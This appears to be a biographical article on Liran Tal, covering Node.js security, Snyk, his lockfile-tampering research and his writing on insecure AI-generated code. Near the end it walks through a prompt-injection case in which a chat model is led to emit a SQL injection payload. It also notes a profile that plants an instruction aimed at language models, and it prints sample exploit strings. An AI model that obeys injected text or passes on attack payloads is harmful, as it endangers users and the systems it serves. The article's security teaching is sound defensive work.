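# Liran Tal: Node.js security, developer advocacy at Snyk, and writing on AI-generated code

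## Career from Linux engineer to developer relations at Snyk

Liran Tal is an Israeli software developer known for his work on the security of Node.js and the npm package registry. Since December 2018 he has worked in developer advocacy at Snyk, a company that sells security tools to programmers.

Node.js is software that runs JavaScript outside the browser, mostly on servers. npm is the main public registry of JavaScript packages and the tool that installs them. Most programs need many packages written by other people, called dependencies, in order to run. In *Open source and generative AI* (2023), an interview with Tabnine, a maker of AI coding assistants, Tal guessed that perhaps 10% of the code in a new project is the developer's own business logic.

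Two kinds of flaw, path traversal and command injection, come up repeatedly in his work. Path traversal lets a user-supplied file name reach files outside the intended folder. If a server saves each upload under the name the user sends, an attacker can begin the name with several `../`, each of which means "one folder up", and overwrite a file elsewhere on the machine. Command injection lets user input run as a command on the server. If a program inserts a user-supplied file name into a command for the operating system's shell, an attacker can submit a name that contains a semicolon and a second command, and the shell will run both. Static analysis (SAST, for static application security testing) uses fixed rules to check source code for flaws like these without running it. One rule might flag every place where text from a web request reaches a file operation unchecked.

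A developer advocate teaches developers outside the company through talks, articles and tools, and relays their views back to it. The job does not fit neatly into one department. Simon Maple, who has held it at Snyk, writes in a SANS profile that he deals with developers, customers, managers and the sales, marketing and engineering teams, often all at once.

### Linux, networks and daloRADIUS

Tal came to software through Linux, which he installed on old computers. He also ran bulletin board systems, the dial-up forums that people used before the internet became common in Israel. His first technology job was at a systems integrator that set up Linux services and Asterisk, an open-source system for telephone calls over the internet. The work was closer to system administration, and he wanted to program. He told Tabnine that one of his next job interviews was a disaster, but that another company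 took a chance on him. One of his first tasks there was to write a state machine in C++, a language he had never used. The head of research and development gave him a book on it, and Tal read for a couple of weeks before he started writing the code.

Tal first became known for daloRADIUS, open-source software for managing Wi-Fi and internet access accounts. When a guest logs on to a hotel's Wi-Fi, the equipment has to check that the account is valid. RADIUS (Remote Authentication Dial In User Service) is a standard protocol for doing this. The access point sends the login details to a central server, which accepts or rejects them and can record how long the guest stays connected and how much data they use. FreeRADIUS is a widely used open-source RADIUS server. daloRADIUS is a web application that shares FreeRADIUS's database, so an administrator can create accounts, see who is online, disconnect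 a user or issue an invoice from a browser.

Tal wrote daloRADIUS because he was building networks for wireless internet providers and wanted a decent way to manage their users, he told Free Software Magazine in *Interview with Liran Tal, author of daloRADIUS*. FreeRADIUS came with a tool called dialupadmin, but its development had stalled. Tal joined a rival project, phpradadmin, and left because its author was too rigid about the design, an attitude Tal said he could relate to now that he ran a project himself. In *daloRADIUS 7th Anniversary*, Tal (2014) dates the founding to April or May 2007, when he had quit a start-up job with no prospects and had plenty of time. SourceForge, which first hosted the code, lists a registration date of 9 April 2007.

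Users mostly sent bug reports and requests, and only occasionally code. Tal estimated that 95% of those requests ended up in a release. Nobody had donated any money by then, and he often turned down paid installation work because it would have slowed development. Tal is the only source for the claim that "a couple of medium-large enterprises" used daloRADIUS. The project has continued under a new lead, and its GitHub page lists Filippo Lauria as main maintainer and Tal as original creator.

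### HP and Nielsen

The only source for month-by-month dates of the jobs that followed is Stackforce's *Liran Tal*, a recruiting site's copy of his LinkedIn profile. It needs some caution because it has daloRADIUS starting in February 2007, two months before the SourceForge registration, and shows no gap between employers that spring, when Tal remembers being out of work. The text also contains an instruction to add a cooking recipe, evidently meant to catch language models that process profiles. Other pages do support the outline from HP onwards.

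According to the copied profile, Tal joined HP in February 2011 as a senior software engineer, became a team lead in October 2013 and left in January 2017. HP split in two during that time, and his part became Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). The Org's *Liran Tal*, a short career summary, also describes him as leading a team there that built a web marketplace. The Org may draw on LinkedIn, so the note on reviewers in Packt's *MEAN Web Development Second Edition*, a programming book whose text he checked, is better evidence. It describes him as leading an engineering team at HPE at the time.

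That book also suggests how Tal, a Linux and PHP programmer, moved to JavaScript. MEAN stands for MongoDB, Express, AngularJS and Node.js, which together make up a complete web application written in JavaScript. According to Stackforce, Tal led the marketplace's move from Drupal, a PHP content management system, to these newer tools. Packt lists him as a core team member of MEAN.js, an open-source framework built on the same four tools. He also founded Kupoya, a social advertising platform, which according to the copied profile overlapped with his HP job and had ended by early 2013.

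According to the same profile, he was an engineering manager at Nielsen Marketing Cloud, the audience-measurement company's advertising-data business, from January 2017 to November 2018. Conference programmes also place him at Nielsen. Infoshare's *Liran Tal* lists him there for a talk on 23 May 2018, and the Linux Foundation's *Keynote Sessions* does the same for a panel with engineers from IBM, LinkedIn and the security company Sqreen. Both appearances were about Node.js security, which was not what Nielsen employed him to work on.

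### The move to Snyk

Tal had spoken at conferences as a hobby for years when someone from Snyk asked whether he wanted to do it full-time. He told Tabnine that he had "no real idea what the role entailed", that such a large career change scared him, and that he thought about it for a couple of months before accepting. In an undated interview with SurviveJS, a site about JavaScript development, he emphasized his security work, saying that writing a book on Node.js security and working with the Node.js Foundation's security working group had made him consider the role seriously. Security had interested him on and off since childhood, and at Snyk it became his full-time work.

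Tal was writing for Snyk by December 2018, the date of the earliest articles on *Liran Tal*, the company's page for his writing. The first, published on 6 December, is a post-mortem for developers on the backdoor that an attacker had put into event-stream, an npm package. Two weeks later he wrote about a serious vulnerability in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers. On 4 January 2019 he published a recruiting post, "Snyk - Your Next Career Move!".

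Tal described his daily work to Tabnine as education, writing and a good deal of freedom to try out his own ideas. The job also involves travel and talks, and *Liran Tal*, his public speaking log, lists 31 events in 2023 and 23 in 2024. He had also begun to look for vulnerabilities in open-source libraries and report them, although he said he was not a security researcher by trade.

Tal gives a small program called is-website-vulnerable as an example of what the job allows. Many websites load old copies of JavaScript libraries with publicly known flaws. In *Quickly find publicly known security vulnerabilities in a website's JS libs*, Tal named jQuery, Bootstrap and Angular as common examples. A developer types one command with a site's address, and the program loads the site in Chrome, identifies its libraries and looks them up in a list of known vulnerabilities. That list is Snyk's own database,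 according to SourceForge's *Is Website Vulnerable*.

The program then exits with code 0 if it found no vulnerabilities, 1 if something went wrong, or 2 if it found vulnerabilities. Automated builds, the scripts that test and publish software after every change, normally stop at any code other than 0, so a team can use the program to make a build fail whenever its website runs a library with a known vulnerability.

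Tal told Tabnine that the tool was a weekend side project with no ticket in the company's planning system, and that it "suddenly exploded" to more than a thousand stars on GitHub, where users star a project to bookmark it or show approval. Consistent with his account, the open-source software catalogue Ecosyste.ms says *is-website-vulnerable* was created on Saturday, 5 October 2019, and had 1,935 stars by late October 2024. Other people contributed, including one who wrote an add-on for GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated builds. Snyk later recommended that set-up on its blog.

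Stars measure attention, not how many teams run the tool or have fixed anything because of it. The tool reports only publicly known flaws in libraries that the browser loads, so it would miss a path traversal bug in the site's own server code. The project was still worthwhile for Snyk, because in one weekend an employee built a free program that introduced many developers to the company's vulnerability database.

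### What Snyk sells

Snyk was founded in 2015. According to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk to cut 14% of workforce in latest round of tech industry* (2022), its original product reads the list of dependencies in a customer's program, finds those with known vulnerabilities or licence problems, and helps fix them. The company later added scanning of the customer's own code and of containers, the sealed bundles in which many companies ship software to their servers. By January 2026, Snyk had changed its pitch and was describing itself as "the leader in secure AI software development" in a job advertisement, *VP, Security Strategy* (2026).

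Snyk has yet to make a profit. City AM's *Snyk founder Guy Podjarny makes surprise return to board after chief executive* reports another annual loss for 2024 on revenue of $278.4 million, up by more than a quarter in a year, with 4,500 customers and almost 1,100 staff.

Tal's employer therefore profits when developers worry about their dependencies and buy a scanner, and his public arguments tend to encourage both. He told SurviveJS that organisations have a hundred developers for every security specialist and that nobody can review every change by hand at that ratio, so developers need good automated tools. The reasoning is sound, and it also supports buying Snyk's products. He does not recommend only those products, however. When Tabnine asked how to choose a trustworthy package, he began with Snyk Advisor, which scores packages on popularity, security, community and maintenance, but he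 also suggested a testing tool from the Node.js project and looking at which packages respected programmers use in their own work.

Snyk's commercial interest matters more now that AI models can do some of what it charges for. *Snyk to lay off 90 employees* (2026), in the Israeli newspaper Globes, describes AI agents that write code and discover vulnerabilities themselves, and reports that Snyk launched a product called Evo in response. The article says it is too early to tell who will win. Tal writes on Snyk's blog about the security of AI-generated code and how well AI models find bugs, and Snyk has a stake in both questions. That is a good reason to look at the data behind his findings, though it doesn't make them wrong.

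### Titles and the layoffs of 2026

Tal started at Snyk as a developer advocate and became director of developer advocacy in January 2021, according to a copied profile on Stackforce. The 2021 OpenJS World speaker page *Liran Tal* and SiliconANGLE's *How Snyk’s approach to application security remedies shift-left shortcomings* (2022) also give the director title. The Stackforce profile lists him as "Head of Developer Relations & Community" from October 2025.

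After that, the pages give different job titles. Tessl's *Liran Tal*, an author page at the company that Snyk's founder Guy Podjarny started in 2024, lists him as "Head of Developer Relations". The Anchor Group's *Liran Tal*, a conference speaker page, has "Senior Director, Developer Relations". Snyk Labs' *Liran Tal* and Snyk's main site both have "Director of Developer Relations". Tal still calls himself a developer advocate in *Hi, I'm Liran*, his GitHub profile. Some of these pages are probably out of date. Snyk is his employer, so its wording is the safest to use, and he is best described as its director of developer relations as of August 2026.

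Snyk has been shrinking, and it is unconfirmed whether Tal kept his job there through the autumn of 2026. The company cut 198 jobs, or 14% of its staff, in October 2022, and Globes counted the 90 layoffs of June 2026 as its fourth round. Tech.eu's *Snyk laid off over 200 employees, revenues top $300M* (2026), published on 1 October, gives a total that may include the June cuts. The latest dated evidence of Tal in the job is an article of 4 August 2026 on Snyk's site about the compromise of an npm package called keyv.

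## Node.js security work, awards and books

### The Node.js Security Working Group

Tal volunteered in the Node.js Security Working Group before he joined Snyk. The group grew out of a decision by the Node.js Foundation, the non-profit that then oversaw Node.js, to take over a project that collected reports of flaws in npm packages. On 30 November 2016 the foundation announced that it wanted a single process for finding and disclosing those flaws and would make the resulting data public (Node.js Foundation, 2016).

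According to an early description, the Node.js Security Working Group's duties included writing security policies, helping package maintainers fix serious bugs and keeping the data on known flaws up to date. Reports of flaws in Node.js itself went instead to people appointed by the project's Technical Steering Committee.

Node.js' *add third party vuln process* sets out a draft procedure for handling flaws in packages. Anyone who found a flaw would report it on HackerOne, a website where organisations receive vulnerability reports. A triage team of seven to ten volunteers would then accept the report, reject it or ask for more information. The draft gave two different deadlines for the team's reply, 48 hours and 72 hours, and a reviewer asked which was right. Once the team accepted a report, one member would follow it up, and the flaw had to become public within 45 days, with another 30 days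 allowed if the maintainer was working on a patch.

In December 2017 the group was looking for people to do this triage, according to NodeSource's *Last Week in Node.js Working Groups* (2017). Tal is not on the early member list, but by 23 February 2018 he was editing the form people filled in on HackerOne. Rafal Janicki, a bug hunter, had complained in *Report Template proposition* that the old form asked for the same information twice.

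That September Tal also joined a discussion about report numbers, which members had been choosing by hand. *refactor report id field to be auto-generating* (2018) proposed generating each number from the current time, and Tal voted to keep the group's full prefix in front of it. He did this administrative work while he was still at Nielsen.

After moving to Snyk, Tal moderated a public session in which Michael Dawson of IBM and Vladimir de Turckheim of Sqreen answered questions. Several questions were about bug bounties, the rewards that some programmes pay for vulnerability reports. The OpenJS Foundation, successor to the Node.js Foundation, summarised the session in its *Node.js Security Working Group AMA Recap*.

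Triage could be difficult even when a report included a working attack. Snyk's *Node.js security* (2020), an account by a member of the group, describes a report about Fastify, a framework for building web servers. Fastify checks incoming requests against a schema, a file that describes valid requests. The report showed that anyone who controlled the schema could run their own code on the server. The group decided that this was not a flaw in Fastify, because developers normally write the schema themselves and Fastify's documentation told them to treat it as trusted. An application that let strangers supply the schema would be at fault.

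### What became of the package work

By June 2020 the group could not keep up. Marcin Hoppe (2020), a member, reported in *Refocusing the Ecosystem Security WG on OpenJS Foundation projects* that 183 high-priority and 83 low-priority findings were waiting. Volunteers were spending time on packages that hardly anyone used, and sometimes tried to reach maintainers of projects that turned out to be abandoned. Hoppe suggested limiting the programme to the OpenJS Foundation's own projects, such as jQuery and Electron, or to packages whose maintainers had agreed to take part.

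Another member, Sam Roberts, pointed out that the group's original purpose had weakened. When it started its public database, npm had no built-in command for checking a project's dependencies, and neither Snyk nor GitHub accepted vulnerability reports. By 2020 both companies were established in the field and GitHub had bought npm.

Tal replied on 9 June. He supported the narrower scope, with a way for other projects to opt in, and also wanted to retire the database. Keeping it in sync with HackerOne was "a cumbersome process for us triage team", he wrote, and the reports were already public there. The discussion was later closed for inactivity.

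On 25 May 2021 Snyk (2021) announced that it was taking over the programme. Every open report was closed, and finders had to resubmit them through Snyk's form because the Node.js project, for privacy reasons, would not share their contact details. Snyk's analysts would verify each report, contact the maintainer and eventually publish the flaw in Snyk's database.

The handover moved this work from a vendor-neutral group to a company that sells products built on vulnerability data. Tal belonged to both, and less than a year earlier he had argued for retiring the neutral database. That is a conflict of interest, but Dawson and de Turckheim, who worked for other companies, also wanted the group to have a narrower role, and a queue of 266 findings was a good reason to narrow it.

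By November 2021 the Node.js policy on HackerOne said that the group no longer handled packages and advised people to contact maintainers directly and in private, so Snyk did not become the only route for reports. The group continued with different work, and in April 2025 its projects included automating Node.js security releases and writing a threat model for maintainers, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Node.js Ecosystem Security Working Group*. By then Tal was an emeritus member, although his GitHub profile still describes him as active.

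Volunteers elsewhere in the JavaScript world have since had a similar problem. In September 2026 the OpenJS Foundation announced that its team that assigns CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for publicly known security flaws, would take a break of almost three weeks. It blamed burnout from a surge in AI-generated vulnerability reports. Two weeks later it launched a programme to pay for bug bounties, CVE coordination and support for maintainers.

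### The lockfile attack

Tal's best-documented security research is about lockfiles. A lockfile is a generated file that records the exact version, source address and checksum of every dependency. A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. npm and Yarn, two tools for installing packages, use lockfiles named `package-lock.json` and `yarn.lock` respectively. The installer follows the lockfile when deciding which versions to fetch and from where, so everyone on a team can install the same packages.

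In Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019), Tal showed how an outsider could exploit this blindspot. He opened a pull request, a proposed change for maintainers to review, to add some well-known dependencies to an open-source package. The dependencies had no known vulnerabilities, their names were spelled correctly and their versions were real, so a reviewer who checked them would have found nothing wrong.

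The attack was in the lockfile, where about 500 lines had changed. GitHub hides changes of that size until the reviewer clicks to expand them, and few people do because the file is machine-generated and tedious to read. Most of the lines were ordinary version updates. Further down, Tal had changed the download source for `ms`, a small package that converts units of time. The project used three versions of `ms`, and he replaced only 2.1.1, which the popular web framework Express needed.

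Here is what such a change looks like, shortened and with each address and checksum on one line. The minus sign marks the old entry and the plus sign its replacement:

```
- ms 2.1.1  registry.yarnpkg.com/ms/-/ms-2.1.1.tgz   sha512-(real file)
+ ms 2.1.1  github.com/lirantal/ms/tarball/master    sha512-(attacker's file)
```

The package's name and version stay the same. The checksum doesn't help, because it only confirms that the download matches the lockfile, which the attacker has edited. Once a maintainer merges the change, the next install fetches the attacker's copy.

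Tal's copy contained a harmless `postinstall` script, which the installer runs automatically after downloading a package. It printed a message and wrote a word to a temporary file. An attacker could use such a script to steal passwords from a developer's computer, or could change `ms` itself so that a backdoor ran later inside the application. npm's `--ignore-scripts` option, which Tal recommends in his talks, would block the script but not the backdoor.

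A GitHub address in the wrong place is fairly easy to spot if someone looks, so Tal suggested a domain such as `registry.npmgs.org` as a better disguise. It differs from the real registry's address by one letter.

Tampered lockfiles are most dangerous for applications. When a developer installs a library as a dependency, npm and Yarn ignore the library's lockfile, so a tampered one mainly threatens the people who work on that library. Tal advised library authors not to use lockfiles, and advised projects to accept lockfile changes only from core maintainers.

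Tal showed that the attack works, but he did not test how often reviewers would miss it or give an example of a criminal using it. His claim that hardly anyone reads these files is plausible but rests on his own experience.

### lockfile-lint and npq

Tal wrote a tool called lockfile-lint to do the checking that reviewers skip. A team adds it to its automated build, and the build fails if an entry in the lockfile breaks one of the team's rules. The documentation for *lockfile-lint* describes these main checks:

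| Check | What it rejects | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Downloads over an unencrypted connection | A malicious file on any site that uses HTTPS |
| Allowed hosts | Addresses outside a list that the team chooses | A malicious package on an allowed host |
| Package names | An address that leads to a differently named package | A malicious release of the right package |
| Integrity | Checksums that are not of the SHA-512 type | A malicious file with its own SHA-512 checksum |

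The allowed-hosts check matters most here. If a team allows only the official registry, the tool rejects both Tal's GitHub address and the misspelled domain. Some teams have legitimate dependencies on GitHub, but if they allow all of `github.com`, Tal's fake `ms` also gets through. They can avoid this by approving each package's full address instead.

The integrity check looks at the type of checksum and does not establish whether the file is safe. Entries with no source address, such as packages installed from the developer's own disk, are also awkward to check because they have no host to compare with the list. The rules are usually in the same repository as the code, so an attacker could try to loosen them in the same pull request. A reviewer is more likely to notice that, because it would be a short change to a file that people do read.

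No lockfile-lint setting would stop an attacker who publishes a malicious version of a genuine package on npm, because the address, name and checksum would all be correct. The event-stream backdoor, the subject of Tal's first article for Snyk, reached its victims this way. He was still covering compromised packages in August 2026, when he wrote about keyv.

Another of his tools, npq, audits a package before npm installs it, so the developer can cancel the installation. The tool had about 1,800 stars on Tal's GitHub profile, where he also keeps a list of security practices for npm users.

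### OWASP and awards

Tal has also contributed to OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit that publishes free security guides and software. By May 2018 he was a core contributor to NodeGoat, a deliberately insecure Node.js application that developers can attack and repair for practice, according to Infoshare's conference programme. He is also an OWASP project lead who promotes the security of the open-source supply chain, according to his author page on Leanpub, a publishing site.

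In 2022 the OpenJS Foundation gave Tal its Pathfinder award for security, one of its first JavaScriptLandia awards, at its conference in Austin. In its citation, which Tal reproduces in *Appreciation & Milestones*, the foundation called him "a tireless advocate for security in the JS ecosystem" and mentioned his service on the Node.js security team. Much of the citation is about teaching developers and helping open-source projects, and it does not include any particular discovery. Matteo Collina, another former member of the working group, also received an award that year.

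Tal is also a GitHub Star. GitHub gives this title to people who share their expertise and influence other developers. It denotes membership of a programme rather than an award for a particular year. Tal's page dates his Schrodinger Open Source Day award to 2023. He received it at an event in Italy, where he gave the opening keynote.

The same page collects praise from other developers. Tal chose the quotations, so they are weak evidence of his overall influence, but a few include details. Neil Craig, a lead technical architect at the BBC, credited Tal's advice for a change to how his team packaged a Node.js service. The team replaced Alpine, a very small version of Linux, with a slim version of Debian. With the same workload, processor use fell by 16.3% and billable time by 17.6%, while memory use rose by 8.6%. The change took five lines of configuration and had little to do with security.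 Craig asked whether anyone knew why it had helped.

### Books

*Essential Node.js Security*, a book about protecting web applications built with Express, had appeared by May 2018, when Infoshare listed Tal as its author. *Web Security: Learning HTTP Security Headers* is narrower and covers security headers, the instructions a server sends with a web page. For example, one header can restrict the browser to encrypted connections to the site, and another can limit where the page loads scripts from.

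Tal wrote *Serverless Security* with Guy Podjarny, Snyk's founder, for O'Reilly. In serverless computing, a developer uploads individual functions and a cloud company runs the machines. The cloud company updates the operating system, but the developer is still responsible for flaws in the functions and their dependencies. The subject suited Snyk, which employed both authors, because its products look for those flaws. Tal also lists *State of Open Source Security 2019*, a Snyk company report, among his publications.

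His later series, *Node.js Secure Coding*, has separate books on command injection, path traversal and code injection. In code injection, an attacker's input runs as JavaScript inside the program, as in the Fastify report. Tal describes the books as close studies of vulnerable code, in which the reader reviews a flaw and then works through the fix.

Command injection is a good example of why a single class of vulnerability can fill a book. Blocking semicolons in file names is not enough, because other special characters can also start a second command in the shell. It is better to start the intended program directly and pass it the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it. Even then, the program might read a name that begins with a hyphen as an option, so the developer has to guard against that too.

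An established publisher released *Serverless Security*, but Tal sells the *Node.js Secure Coding* books himself through Lulu, a self-publishing service. He also has an author page on Leanpub, another self-publishing service.

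## How he came to write about AI-generated code

In spring 2023 Tal travelled to London to give a talk on path traversal at the CityJS conference. He told Tabnine that he was reviewing his slides the evening before the talk when he decided to open with a story. He asked ChatGPT for a file-upload route, the part of a web server that receives and stores a file, for a Node.js application built on Fastify. He wanted it to work without any dependencies.

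The first version looked good but lacked one method. Tal fixed that, and ChatGPT generated the code again. He had also noticed that the first version saved the file unsafely, but he didn't mention it because he wanted to see how ChatGPT would handle it. The second version had the same kind of flaw. Tal opened his talk with the code and told Tabnine that he "didn't have to work hard to find an example at all".

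### The flaw in the upload route

Tabnine did not print that code. Snyk later made the same kind of request to a newer ChatGPT model and printed the answer in *Vibe Coding a Node.js File Upload API Results in Security Vulnerability*. The article is undated, but it mentions Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. This line contains the flaw:

```
const filePath = path.join(uploadDir, data.filename);
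```

Here `uploadDir` is the folder for uploads and `data.filename` is the name that came with the user's file. Suppose the application is in `/srv/app` and keeps uploads in `/srv/app/uploads`. The function `path.join` puts the two parts together and then works out any `..`:

```
/srv/app/uploads + photo.jpg     ->  /srv/app/uploads/photo.jpg
/srv/app/uploads + ../server.js  ->  /srv/app/server.js
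```

If `server.js` is the application's main program and the server has permission to change it, the upload overwrites it, and the attacker's code runs the next time the server starts.

Some upload libraries strip folders from a file name before passing it to the application, so this attack would not work on every server that contains the line. Snyk's evidence was a warning from its own scanner, and the article does not show a successful attack. Snyk describes the printed code as working, but it would not start because it declares `fastify` twice.

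A safe version lets the server choose the name and checks where the file will end up:

```
const folder = path.resolve('/srv/app/uploads');
const target = path.resolve(folder, crypto.randomUUID());
if (!target.startsWith(folder + path.sep)) throw new Error('Invalid path');
```

The random name already prevents the attack. The check on the last line is there in case another programmer goes back to using the user's file names. It includes the separator after the folder name because `/srv/app/uploads-old` also starts with `/srv/app/uploads`.

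### Why rejecting ".." is not enough

A simpler repair is to refuse any name that contains `..`. In *What are AI hallucinations and why should developers care?* (16 August 2023), Snyk suggested this for a function that reads files, then admitted that the result was still vulnerable and invited readers to work out why. One reason is that the function looks in the folder that holds the program, so a user could request the source code, or a settings file containing passwords, without typing `..`. In an upload route, the check would not stop a user from overwriting someone else's `photo.jpg` by sending another file with the same name.

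Tal found two more ways around such filters in *Will You Accept These GPT 4o Secure Coding Recommendations?*, an undated article that mentions Claude 3.5 and so is from mid-2024 at the earliest. He had built a banking application with a deliberate path traversal flaw in the code that fetches statements. He gave Snyk's warning about the flaw to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and asked for a fix.

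The first suggestion rejected names that began with `/` or `..`. An attacker could get past it with `./../../../etc/passwd`, which begins with a single dot, meaning the current folder.

The second suggestion used `path.basename`, which keeps only what follows the last slash. That would normally work, but another part of the application decoded the name afterwards. An attacker could write each slash as `%2f`, its code in web addresses, so that `path.basename` would find no slashes. The decoding step would then restore `../../../etc/passwd`. Checking the final path just before opening the file would have stopped both attacks.

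Two bad suggestions for one purpose-built application are too few to estimate a failure rate. Tal also recognised that the model had not seen how the rest of the code handled the file name. That limitation matters less for today's coding agents, which read files, run tools and edit code in a loop, and so can find the decoding step themselves.

### From one story to a regular subject

On 8 November 2023, Tal and Simon Maple, then his colleague at Snyk, gave a Linux Foundation webinar sponsored by Snyk, *AI Hallucinations and Manipulation*. They had ChatGPT write code live that contained a path traversal flaw and a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker's script run in another person's browser when that person opens a web page.

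Tal's undated conference talk *Can Machines Dream of Secure Code?* covered more topics. He began with a real vulnerability in Rocket.Chat, a popular messaging program, to show how easily developers overlook security flaws. He also warned that coding assistants learn from the project they are used on, so they repeat any insecure patterns already in it.

One of his examples is a function that makes user text safe to show on a web page. AI assistants write one that works for ordinary text, where the main danger is a `<` that starts a new tag. But the function is unsafe if the developer puts the text inside a tag's attribute, because a quotation mark can end the attribute and let an attacker add another one containing a script. Tal blames the developer for this, since the assistant had no information about where the text would go.

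Another example is closer to his work on npm. Researchers asked a model which package to install for a particular database, and one of its three suggestions did not exist. An attacker who guesses such a name can publish a malicious package under it and wait for someone to install it on the model's advice.

### Less effort, less checking

Tal explained his thinking most fully in *Can AI Tools Be Trusted with Security-Critical Code?*, a 15 October 2024 episode of Tessl's podcast The AI Native Dev. Maple, who had since left Snyk, hosted it.

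Tal argued that developers check AI suggestions less because accepting them takes so little effort. Someone copying code from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had to select and paste it, and saw other answers, votes and objections on the same page. With an AI assistant in the editor, a developer only has to press Tab to accept a suggestion.

Maple doubted that this made much difference. He thought developers had always glanced at an answer, decided it looked reasonable, pasted it in and run it to see if it worked. Tal agreed that some had, but said the small effort involved had made them think for "one, two, three seconds" first.

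In May 2023 Tal had taken the other side, telling Tabnine that pasting code from ChatGPT was "not really that new" because developers had long done the same with Stack Overflow. When the interviewers pointed out that Stack Overflow had votes to indicate quality, he called their concern valid. The interview also includes the remark that AI code is "probably no worse than code written by a developer". The layout suggests an interviewer said this, but Tal did not object. He did warn that AI would be a much larger concern once it was inside the editor, because copying from a chat window still took some effort. By the time of the podcast he was talking about AI inside the editor, so his harsher view partly follows from that warning.

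Some evidence supports Maple's objection. Snyk discovered a widespread flaw called ZipSlip, in which a malicious archive uses the file names inside it to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Snyk found the vulnerable code in a Stack Overflow answer whose many upvotes had not protected the people who copied it. Tal cites Stanford research in which developers with AI tools wrote significantly less secure code. That fits his argument, but it doesn't establish that they checked less because accepting code was easier.

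### An AI's answer is untrusted input

Tal's second argument is about applications that use a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Developers learn not to trust what users type, but they may trust an LLM's answer because it comes from a company such as OpenAI, even though a user can influence that answer. One method is prompt injection, planting text in what an LLM reads so that the LLM follows it as an instruction.

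Tal (2024), in *How to mitigate security issues in GenAI code and LLM integrations*, gave a worked example on 11 September, a month before the podcast. A chat application saves only the model's answers to its database, and nothing the user typed. It does this by pasting each answer between quotation marks in a command written in SQL, the language of many databases. A user asks the model for an example of an attack on such a command, supplies the text to include and requests an answer without line breaks. The model helpfully complies, and the application builds something like this:

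```
INSERT INTO conversations (ai_response) VALUES ("Example: "); DROP TABLE users; --")
```

The quotation mark and bracket inside the answer end the first command early. The database then runs the second command, which deletes the table of users. The two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, which is why the user asked for no line breaks.

Tal's printed version would not delete the table, because his attack text uses a single quotation mark and the application puts double ones around the answer. An attacker would only have to change that one character to make it work. The usual defence is a parameterised query, which sends the answer separately from the command so the database never treats it as SQL.

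The article also describes a recipe application in which the developer instructed the model to treat the user's list of ingredients as dangerous but trusted the model's output. Copilot then suggested code that put the name of the model's first recipe straight into a shell command, which allows command injection.

In a third example, a user asks the model to fix an image tag that contains a script, and the application inserts the repaired tag into the page. In this example, the script would run only in that user's browser, but it would endanger others if the application showed them the conversation.

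This argument is stronger than the one about effort because it doesn't depend on how good the model is. In the SQL example, a correct and helpful answer carries the attack.

### Does asking for secure code help?

Maple asked in the podcast whether asking an assistant for secure code has any effect. Tal replied, "Does not work at all from the experiments that we have done". He described videos in which Brian Clark, a member of his team, asked assistants for a simple Node.js application and added that he would be fired if it had any security issues. Snyk's scanner still found vulnerabilities. Tal said he could not claim that this always happened. The videos are good evidence that such a plea does not guarantee secure code, but Tal did not mention testing the same requests without it.

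In *BaxBench*, Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) tested AI-written server applications more systematically. They combined 28 applications with 14 programming frameworks to make 392 tasks, checked whether each program worked, and then attacked it. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, produced working code in 62% of tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against around half of each model's working programs.

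*The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026) reports that a general reminder to follow security best practices helped reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, but not other models. GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, so Tal may have been roughly right about the assistants he was using in 2024.

Reminders clearly helped a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) quotes the model's BaxBench results as of 4 October 2026. The last column below can be calculated from the other two.

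| Request | Working programs | Working and secure | Share of working programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 35% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 22% |
| Reminder naming the exact weaknesses | 80.9% | 68.6% | 15% |

Newer models still do badly on harder tasks. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to rewrite the code around 150 real vulnerabilities. None of the 450 tasks mentioned security. Claude Fable 5 did best, producing code that was both working and secure in 25.1% of tasks. The researchers favoured difficult cases, so this figure is not an estimate for everyday code.

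They then added one sentence asking for secure code and reran four of the six models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, and two others gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one point. About half of the solutions that the three most improved models gave to path-handling tasks, Tal's original subject, now worked and were secure. The claim "does not work at all" is therefore wrong for most of these models, although even the best of them still failed more than half of the tasks.

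Wu and colleagues also found support for Tal's 2023 concern that models learn from insecure code. Security experts who examined failed attempts found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code, including its vulnerability.

More detailed instructions can help further. Farinha gave Claude Opus 4.7 security requirements chosen for each of 59 short Python tasks, and the number of path traversal tests its code passed rose from 16 to 30 out of 34. But the stricter code failed some functional tests, so the share of programs that passed every test did not rise significantly. Farinha also wrote the manual that the requirements came from.

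Asking for security can also bring in more dependencies. Andročec had Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex build 100 applications each, with and without a paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph cut scanner warnings by about a third, and serious warnings about the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. But the average number of packages an application directly required rose from about three to more than six, and serious warnings about dependencies rose from 198 to 344.

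Tal had raised this problem in the podcast, saying that a suggestion that imports five packages creates a much bigger security concern than one that adds 20 lines of code. In Andročec's experiment, the number of serious dependency warnings depended heavily on the choice of package. Among the Node.js applications built with the security paragraph, 67 used at least one of a few password, session or database packages that rely on older build tools, and these applications averaged about five serious warnings each. Another 12 used only alternatives that did the same jobs without those tools, and had none.

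## Testing AI security reviewers and agent tools

Developers also ask coding agents to look for flaws in code, often with a ready-made command such as `/security-review`. In his 2026 essay *LLM Security Automation Isn’t a Drop-In Scanner Yet*, Tal argues that such a review is useful but should not be the only basis for deciding whether code ships. He would leave that decision to tools that give the same answer every time, and use the LLM to suggest possible flaws and ways to test for them. He wants proof, such as a failing test, before an LLM's finding blocks a release.

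### Run drift and false findings

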